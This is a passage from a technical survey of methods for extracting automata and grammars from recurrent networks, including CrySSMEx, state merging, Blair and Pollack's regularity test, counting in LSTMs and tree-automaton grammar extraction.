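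The same problem affects the comparison between L* and clustering. Dave and colleagues score automata by their accuracy on the target language, whereas L* is designed to reproduce the network. On a partly trained network, L* therefore reproduces the network's errors and may need many extra states to do so, as Weiss and colleagues had found. Clustering with a majority vote tends to remove such errors.

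Clustering also had the advantage of several attempts. For each network, Dave and colleagues clustered the hidden states five times, with increasing numbers of clusters, and kept the automaton that did best on validation strings. They ran L* only once per network and observed that its result depended heavily on the first counterexamples it received.

These results make clustering the better choice for recovering the language from an imperfect network, but they don't show that clustering describes the network better. On the Dyck languages, clustering extracted more accurate automata from O2RNNs than from GRUs, even though the GRUs were the more accurate networks.

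### Regions that follow behaviour

Henrik Jacobsson designed a method that leaves fewer of these decisions to the analyst. Jacobsson's earlier review, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, had found that every technique followed the same four steps, from quantization to minimization, but none combined them in a principled way. According to Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, the review also found that most techniques worked only on networks with at most three dimensions, where a plot of the hidden states was often more informative than the extracted machine.

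Jacobsson's 2006 thesis, which has the same main title as the review, includes a section headed "RNN-RE, fool's gold?" (RNN-RE means rule extraction from RNNs). Frank and Jacobsson explain that the method the thesis introduces starts from a premise Kolen shared, that the distance between hidden states is a poor guide to what the network will do next.

The method is called CrySSMEx, short for Crystallizing Substochastic Sequential Machine Extractor. It works as follows:

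1. Run the network on a set of strings and record every input symbol, hidden vector and output symbol.
2. Treat the whole hidden space as one region, and count how often each symbol leads from one region to another. The counts give a machine whose transitions have probabilities.
3. Find the regions with more than one output. Label the vectors in each by their outputs, and split the region so as to separate the labels.
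4. If a region has a single output but a symbol leads from it to several regions, label its vectors by the region that comes next, and split it along those labels.
5. Merge regions that the recorded data cannot tell apart, rebuild the machine, and repeat until every probability is 0 or 1.

On the parity network with its original weights, a grid with q = 3 mixes "even" and "odd" values. CrySSMEx would start with one region containing both accepting and rejecting values and split it between them. Neither new region would have a conflict, so the algorithm would stop with the correct automaton. CrySSMEx bases its splits on the conflicts that the majority vote in k-means extraction hides.

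In the thesis, Jacobsson describes the method as parameter-free, but it still involves decisions, one of which concerns step 5. The recorded strings may never show what a certain symbol does in a certain region, so the data can allow merging region A with B and B with C, but not A with C. The original version merged only regions that were compatible with exactly the same set of other regions.

Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, loosened this rule and merged all three. The looser rule happened to work in their experiment, but they warn that it could collapse the whole machine into a single state, because a region with no recorded transitions out of it is compatible with every other region.

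### One analysis, two networks

Frank and Jacobsson used CrySSMEx to compare two echo state networks. In an echo state network, the weights into and within the recurrent layer are fixed, usually at random values, and training adjusts only the output weights. Both networks had the same 100 recurrent units and learned to predict the next word in simple English sentences with a 26-word vocabulary.

The two networks differed only in their input weights. The first network's weights came from counts of which words follow which in the training sentences, so nouns had weights similar to those of other nouns, and verbs had weights similar to those of other verbs. The second network had the same weights in a random order.

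In training, male nouns never appeared as subjects and female nouns never appeared as objects. The test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys like girls that men see". Frank and Jacobsson ran both networks on 2,700 such sentences and on another 2,700 with the same structure but the familiar roles. They reduced each prediction to one of five categories, such as noun or verb, and applied CrySSMEx:

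| Round of splitting | Network with adjusted weights | Network with shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not finished | 3 states |
| 2 | not finished | 7 states |
| 3 | 6 states, finished | not finished |
| 12 | – | 190 states, finished |

The six-state machine treats male and female nouns identically and makes no ungrammatical predictions on the 5,400 sentences. The other network often predicted that one noun would follow another, which the grammar never allows, and the 190-state machine extracted from it reproduces all of this erratic behaviour.

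Of these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence against the idea that the analyst produces the automaton. Both networks had the same sentences, output categories and extraction method, so the difference between 6 and 190 states must come from the networks. However, the study compared only one pair of networks. Each sentence had seven words, including the end marker, and the hidden state was reset before each one, so the experiment could not show whether the six states would remain stable over a long input.

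Training also had little effect on how the six states formed, because it never changed the recurrent layer. Frank and Jacobsson explain that each word pulls the hidden state towards its own point, and that the points for similar words are close together because those words have similar input weights. The clusters Kolen had found in untrained networks formed for much the same reason.

The unfinished machines were also useful. The seven-state version showed why the second network failed to predict the end of the sentence after the final verb. The network was likely to predict an ending from only one state, which it could enter only after a female noun. In the test sentences, the noun before the final verb was always male.

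A network that generalizes well can still yield a large automaton. Jacobsson and colleagues had earlier applied CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that made no grammatical errors on 200 new sentences. The method took 38 rounds and ended with a machine too large to read easily. Several continuations are often grammatical, and an exact machine has to reproduce the one the network predicts each time. The machines from early rounds were much easier to read but less accurate. The first one, with five states, sometimes predicted the end of a sentence where the network never did.

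### Merging thresholds and longer training

In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, William Merrill and Nikolaos Tsilivis start with a tree that has a separate state for each prefix of the sampled strings, labeled with the network's classification of that prefix. They then merge two states if their labels match and their hidden vectors point in nearly the same direction. The analyst sets the minimum cosine similarity for a merge (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) rather than a number of clusters.

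Their example is Tomita 2, the repetitions of one two-symbol pattern. They count two states for its smallest automaton because they leave out the rejecting state from which no string can recover:

| Minimum similarity | Automaton before minimization |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 states, accepts only the empty string |
| 0.6 | 4 states, nearly minimal |
| 0.99 | 11 states, correct and reducible to 2 |

As with the number of clusters, dividing too finely is safer than dividing too coarsely.

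The analyst can also set this threshold in a principled way. Suppose a network has 100 tanh units whose values are always very close to 1 or −1. Two states that differ in one unit agree in the other 99, so their similarity is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. A threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart, while a threshold of 0.5 could merge states that differ in 24 units. The argument depends on the units being close to 1 or −1, which the analyst can measure.

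With the threshold at 0.99 and 300 sampled strings, Merrill and Tsilivis recovered the correct automaton for Tomita 1 to 6 every time, and for Tomita 7 with three of five random samples. For comparison, they ran k-means extraction with 20 clusters, which also succeeded on the first six grammars but produced a one-state automaton with 57% accuracy for Tomita 7. Wang and colleagues had used k-means to extract a correct automaton for Tomita 7 from different networks and strings, so results on one grammar don't establish a fixed success rate for the method.

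The number of strings the analyst needed depended on how long the network had been trained. Merrill and Tsilivis compared networks trained on Tomita 6 for 2 and for 20 passes through the data. Both correctly classified all the validation strings, which were twice as long as the training strings, but the analyst needed far fewer strings to extract the correct automaton from the network trained for 20 passes. On Tomita 1 to 6, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall as training continued, with occasional sharp rises.

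They suggest that training keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes the units towards 1 and −1 and brings redundant states together. They present this as speculation, though it fits the mergers that van Rossem and Saxe later observed on parity. An analyst who looked only at accuracy would have thought the two networks equally easy to analyse. But longer training does not always help, as Tiňo and colleagues found with their two-unit network.

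### Choices that decide what the automaton describes

How the analyst divides the hidden space matters little for a well-trained network that classifies strings, as long as the division is fine enough. It matters much more if the network is small or only partly trained. Other choices affect the automaton no matter how well the network has learned, because they determine what it models.

The most important is the choice of output symbols. Frank and Jacobsson point out that if every output gets the same label, the extracted machine has one state and says nothing, while labels that are too detailed produce a bloated one. The parity network, with its original weights and a starting value of 0.60, shows how large the effect can be:

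| What the analyst records as the output | States in the smallest exact machine |
|---|---|
| the same label for every value | 1 |
| accept or reject | 2 |
| the value rounded to one decimal place | 11 |

The last machine needs a starting state, an "even" and an "odd" state for each of the next four steps as the values move outwards, and a final pair where they stay at 0.9 and 0.1. All three machines describe the same network exactly, so the observers' paradox holds in this limited sense. A task with accept and reject verdicts determines in advance what to record, but someone studying a network that predicts words has to choose between recording words, word classes or probabilities.

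The analyst also chooses which strings to record, and this choice can affect the automaton. In the second machine Jacobsson and colleagues extracted, the end-of-sentence marker could lead to a state that the network could leave only on a female noun, although every recorded sentence began with a male one. They traced this to the last sentence in the recording, which had no word after it to show where the state belonged.

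If a method stops when its machine becomes deterministic, the machine accounts for only the recorded data. For example, given only the doubling map's run from 0.2, CrySSMEx could stop at the same four-state machine that fails for a run from 0.2001.

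## Networks that no finite automaton matches

An extracted automaton can disagree with its network on long inputs because the network's states drift. The networks of Zeng and colleagues and of Tiňo and colleagues, for example, learned regular languages but lost their states as the input got longer. The two can also disagree because the network computes something that needs an unlimited number of states. In that case, every finite automaton disagrees with the network on some strings, and the network's answers may be the correct ones.

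A finite automaton can still match a drifting network exactly. The automaton for Tiňo and colleagues' two-unit network needs only two extra chains of states, whereas a network that counts without limit would need an infinite chain.

### Dynamical recognizers

In *The Induction of Dynamical Recognizers*, Pollack (1991) suggested that training can produce networks of the second kind. A dynamical recognizer has a continuous space of states, a starting point, one transformation of the space for each input symbol, and a decision function that accepts or rejects the final point. A DFA is the special case in which only finitely many points are reachable. Pollack requires the transformations and the decision function to be simple, because a powerful decision function could do all the computing itself.

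Pollack trained second-order networks on Tomita's original examples, which include only 15 to 24 strings per language. None of the networks learned the smallest automaton for its examples. To see what they had learned, Pollack divided the hidden space into small cubes and counted how many each network visited. If a network has finitely many hidden states, this count stops rising once the cubes are small enough. For grammar 7, the count kept rising as the cubes shrank, and the visited points had a fractal dimension of about 1.4, between that of a line and a surface. This means that halving the width of the cubes multiplies the count by roughly 2^1.4, or 2.6.

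Pollack proposed, without proof, that the class of the language depends on where the decision boundary cuts the set of points that the network settles into. Under this hypothesis, a cut between separate points or cycles gives a regular language, a cut through a self-similar region gives a context-free one, and a cut through a chaotic region gives a context-sensitive one.

A language can be regular even if the number of hidden states the network visits keeps rising. The parity network whose hidden state includes a second, irrelevant number visits infinitely many points, but these fall into only two equivalence classes. A test for non-regularity therefore has to count equivalence classes rather than hidden states.

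### A test for regularity

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised such a test. Their networks had two tanh units and 17 adjustable numbers, including the starting point. The test finds all the points the network can reach from its starting point, then applies the group-splitting algorithm used for minimization to those points instead of to an extracted table.

If the splitting stops, the groups are the states of a DFA that matches the network exactly. It never stops if the network's language is not regular.

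A computer can only approximate this. Blair and Pollack replaced the space with a lattice of points and rounded the result of every step to the nearest point, so the procedure always ended. They ran it on lattices of 200 × 200 and 500 × 500 points. If the two resulting automata are the same size, the language is probably regular, and if their sizes are very different, it is probably non-regular. Giles and colleagues had used much the same procedure on coarse grids to find a good automaton, but Blair and Pollack used fine grids to find out whether an exact one exists.

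They trained one network on each of Tomita's sets of examples:

| Tomita grammar | Passes through the data | States, 200 × 200 | States, 500 × 500 | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 600 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 400 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4 | 200 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 800 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 200 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6 | 600 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
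| 7 | 600 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

All seven networks had learned their examples at the first stage shown, but five seemed to have learned non-regular languages. Two of these became regular with more training, while the networks for grammars 2, 3 and 7 were still non-regular after 10,000 passes.

For grammar 4, the finer lattice produced as many as 2,564 states after pass 371 and Tomita's four-state automaton after pass 372, although the weights had moved by only 0.004. Pollack had seen a similar jump in a network learning odd parity. At pass 84, its outputs for increasingly long runs of 1s still converged on a single value, but from pass 85 they alternated between two.

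Grammar 5 shows how much judgement the test requires. The size fell at the finer resolution, so Blair and Pollack concluded that the language was regular and that the coarser lattice had blurred it. The network's hidden states formed no visible clusters, so an analyst looking for clusters might have concluded that it had no finite set of states.

Blair and Pollack call their results strong evidence rather than proof. A regular network that needed a lattice finer than 500 × 500 would look non-regular. The method also becomes impractical for larger networks, since even three units require 125 million lattice points at 500 points per dimension.

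The sparse training data may explain why so many of the networks were non-regular. Infinitely many languages fit 20 strings, and Blair and Pollack found that a small network can reach a non-regular language more easily than the small automaton Tomita intended. They suggest that fuller training sets might prevent this. Most later extraction studies used hundreds or thousands of strings, so the proportion of five in seven probably does not apply to them.

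Regularity also differs from state stability. The states of the parity network with halved weights are not stable under noise, but the network would still pass the test with two states at both resolutions, because rounding its state to a lattice point never moves it across 0.5.

### Counting by halving and doubling

No DFA recognises aⁿbⁿ, which is the language rⁿlⁿ in different letters. Pollack describes a one-number device for balanced parentheses that also works here with a small addition:

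- The state x starts at 1.
- Each a halves x.
- Each b doubles x, except that 1 becomes 0 and stays there.
- The device accepts if x ends above 0.75.

The added yes-or-no memory rejects any string in which an a follows a b. On aaabbb, x goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, then back through 0.25 and 0.5 to 1, and the device accepts the string.

After the network reads n a's, x is 2^−n. No two of these states are equivalent, because n b's return 2^−n to 1 but don't return any of the others to 1. The network therefore has infinitely many equivalence classes. The states get closer together near zero, so halving the width of the analyst's grid cells separates only one more count.

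Now suppose that a disturbance of up to 0.01 in either direction hits x after the last a:

| Number of a's | Exact state | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1250 | 0.1150 to 0.1350 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 to 0.0725 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0213 to 0.0413 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.0056 to 0.0256 |

The ranges of x after five and six a's overlap, so the device cannot reliably distinguish these counts, whatever input follows. Five b's multiply any error in x by 32. The device wrongly rejects a⁵b⁵, which ends at 0.68, if the disturbance lowers x after five a's, and wrongly accepts a⁶b⁵, which ends at 0.82, if the disturbance raises x after six a's.

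The b's apply the same doubling that Kolen used to show how small differences grow. The analyst in his example fails because of this growth, but the device here depends on it to make tiny differences near zero large enough again to determine the answer.

With this much noise, the device is reliable only up to n = 4. The smallest DFA that accepts aⁿbⁿ up to a limit N has 2N + 2 states: N + 1 for the a's read so far, N for the b's still to come, and one for strings that have failed. N = 4 therefore requires ten states. Reducing the noise to 0.001 raises the limit to 7, which requires 16 states. This agrees with Maass and Orponen's theorem on noisy networks.

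Rounding also limits the device. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 1 can be halved 1,074 times without error, but the next halving rounds to zero, so on an ordinary computer the device is a finite automaton with 2,150 states.

A much smaller DFA would describe the device badly; one with ten states accepts nothing beyond a⁴b⁴. Even the full DFA, with 2,150 states, mostly reflects the limits of the arithmetic. It lists every count separately, whereas the rule "halve, then double" takes one line and stays the same at any precision. Blair and Pollack make a similar point about their own networks, whose 17 numbers are about as compact as a small automaton.

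### Simple networks that learn to count

Small recurrent networks can learn a version of this device. Rodriguez and Wiles describe a trained network that counts by contracting on the a's and expanding at a matching rate on the b's. The network spreads the contraction and expansion across its hidden units and uses a saddle point to pass from one phase to the other. The saddle point helps this network count, whereas a saddle point in the network of Tiňo and colleagues made unstable states look stable.

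In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues examined how hard this solution is to learn. They trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of aⁿbⁿ up to n = 10, and tested them up to n = 12. About 20% of the networks succeeded on average, and 60% with the best settings. The roughly 200 successful networks they analysed all used essentially the same method. One hidden unit swings back and forth around a fixed point in shrinking steps as the network reads a's, and the other swings outwards from a fixed point as it reads b's. The network predicts the end of the string when the second unit crosses a threshold.

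A simplified calculation shows why this takes such precise weights. Suppose each a moves the first unit to the other side of its fixed point and multiplies its distance by s. The counts n and n + 2 are then on the same side, separated by

sⁿ(1 − s²)

For counts of 10 and 12, this gap is about 0.0007 if s is 0.5, but 0.067 if s is about 0.91. Counting further requires s to be closer to 1, which also brings the matching factor for the b's, 1/s, closer to 1 from above. At 1, the behaviour changes abruptly from swings that die away to swings that persist. One unit therefore needs a factor just below 1 and the other a factor just above it.

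Bodén and colleagues found the successful weights near the border, where the error changed so steeply and irregularly that training often reached a solution and then pushed the network out of it.

### Counting in LSTMs

An LSTM can count by adding instead of multiplying. It updates its memory cell c by

c(t) = f(t) c(t−1) + i(t) u(t)

where f and i are gates between 0 and 1 and u is a proposed change between −1 and 1. With both gates at 1, setting u to 1 on each a and −1 on each b makes the cell count up and down. Neighbouring counts stay 1 apart however large they get. If every step added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the total would reach half a count at n = 25, whereas the halving device already fails at n = 5 after a single disturbance of that size.

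*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) distinguishes architectures by their ability to count. LSTMs and ReLU networks can count in dedicated units, but GRUs and tanh networks keep their values between −1 and 1, so with finite precision they run out of distinct values. The languages that can be recognised by counting do not correspond to a level of Chomsky's hierarchy. A machine with a few counters that reads its input once can recognise aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which is context-sensitive, but not palindromes over two letters, which are context-free.

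They then trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten hidden units:

| Language | Longest n in training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | correct up to n = 256 | also accepts an extra b above n = 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 50 | correct up to n = 100 | accepts a⁹b¹⁰c¹² |

Beyond n = 256, the first LSTM rejected aⁿbⁿ and accepted strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues trace this to gates that are not fully open or shut, so a cell might rise by 0.99 on each a and fall by only 0.98 on each b. The mismatch in their LSTM must have been much smaller than 0.01. If the boundary between accepting and rejecting lay half a count from zero, a mismatch of about 0.002 per pair of symbols would add up to that distance at n = 256.

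This LSTM fails for both reasons given at the start of this section. Its rule needs an unlimited number of states, and its count drifts. Nothing in the update pulls a count of 7.3 back to 7, and Chung and colleagues later proved that affine updates in general have this weakness. Strictly speaking, the LSTM is also a finite automaton, because 32-bit arithmetic can no longer add 1 once a count reaches 16,777,216. But a DFA for aⁿbⁿ up to that limit would have more than 33 million states.

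The length of string a network can handle correctly depends heavily on the training method. Gers and Schmidhuber claimed in *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* that their recurrent networks were the first to learn aⁿbⁿcⁿ. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (2002), Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber replaced ordinary gradient descent with a method that also tracks the uncertainty of each weight. Networks trained this way on the ten shortest strings gave correct answers up to n = 1,000 and beyond, far longer than Weiss and colleagues later achieved with longer training strings.

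Later work has produced counting networks with proofs of their accuracy. Minimum description length training aims to minimise the combined length of the network's description and the data encoded with its help, which favours small networks with simple weights. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) gives a network for aⁿb²ⁿ that adds 2 to a hidden unit for every a, and proves that its predicted probabilities are within 10^−6 of the correct ones on every string in the language. Testing a sample of strings could not establish this for the whole language. The proof covers only strings in the language, so it does not by itself rule out that the network also accepts strings with the right numbers of letters in the wrong order.

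Minimising the usual measures of error may not produce a network that counts exactly. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) cites an earlier proof that, for a simple ReLU network, the weights that count perfectly do not minimise those measures. It examines the same question for LSTMs by building an optimal one by hand, though its results are mostly experimental. If the proof's result also holds for LSTMs, longer training would not necessarily remove the drift that Weiss and colleagues saw.

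### Extracting grammars instead of automata

When a network counts, L* keeps finding counterexamples and returns larger and larger DFAs. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for the pattern by which each DFA grows into the next and converts it into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. For aⁿbⁿ, the ideal DFAs with n limited to 1, 2, 3 and 4 have 4, 6, 8 and 10 states, and each adds one level of nesting. The corresponding grammar rule wraps an existing string in another a and b. The method covers only some context-free grammars.

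*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) uses trees instead. The analyst first declares which symbols open a bracket, which close one and which do neither. Every balanced string then corresponds to a tree whose branches show which brackets match. A tree automaton needs only finitely many states to read such a tree, because the tree's shape already records the nesting. A version of L* can learn this automaton by querying the network on strings, and a last step turns the automaton into a grammar. The method is limited to *visibly pushdown* languages, in which each symbol determines whether the machine adds to its stack, removes from it or leaves it unchanged. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) point out that palindromes are not among these languages. The method also excludes aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which an LSTM can learn up to a considerable length but no context-free grammar can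 generate.

A grammar summarises a counting network better than a DFA with hundreds of states, but it idealises the network in the same way as the small automata extracted from drifting networks. A grammar for aⁿbⁿ covers every n, whereas the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues fails after n = 256. Yellin and Weiss suggest that the grammar could therefore help the network classify deeply nested strings, where the network's accuracy falls. When the aim is to verify the network, however, the difference is an error in the grammar.

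Kolen and Pollack meant the observers' paradox to apply to context-free and context-sensitive languages too. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) found a case of the observer's influence in the 2021 tree method. When the learner queries a tree that does not represent a balanced string, the method rejects it without consulting the network. The grammar it returns can therefore never generate an unbalanced string, even if the network accepts one.

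Da Silva and Yovine tested this on a transformer trained to recognise balanced brackets of one kind. The older method made 136 queries and returned exactly the correct grammar, with two rules. However, it had supplied the answers to 78 queries about unbalanced strings itself, in place of the network, which would have accepted in 33 of those cases. When da Silva and Yovine gave the learner the network's actual answers, it made 12,001 queries about unbalanced strings, and the network accepted in 9,535 cases. These figures do not give an error rate, because the learner chose the queries and different trees can represent the same string. But they show that the older method extracted the correct grammar from a network that had not learned to reject unbalanced strings.

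The result was similar for an artificial target that accepts every string, for which the older method returned a grammar of balanced strings. But on 15 targets that really were visibly pushdown languages, none of 24,228 such questions revealed a hidden acceptance.

da Silva and Yovine repair the method by consulting the network on unbalanced strings too, and by learning a tree automaton that includes its answers. For the transformer, this automaton has 53 states instead of two. The grammar derived from it still covers only balanced strings, so an analyst who reads only the grammar will still miss the errors.

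The analyst decides what counts as acceptance, but once that is fixed, anyone can test the grammar against the network. If the network accepts a string that the grammar excludes, the grammar does not describe the network correctly. An analyst who uses a richer model can still make a bad assumption, but querying the network can expose it.

Another safeguard for regular languages is that each has a unique smallest DFA. Da Silva and Yovine note that visibly pushdown languages in general do not have one. Two analysts could therefore extract different machines from the same network, both correct and neither reducible to the other, and could not use the network's answers to choose between the two sets of states.
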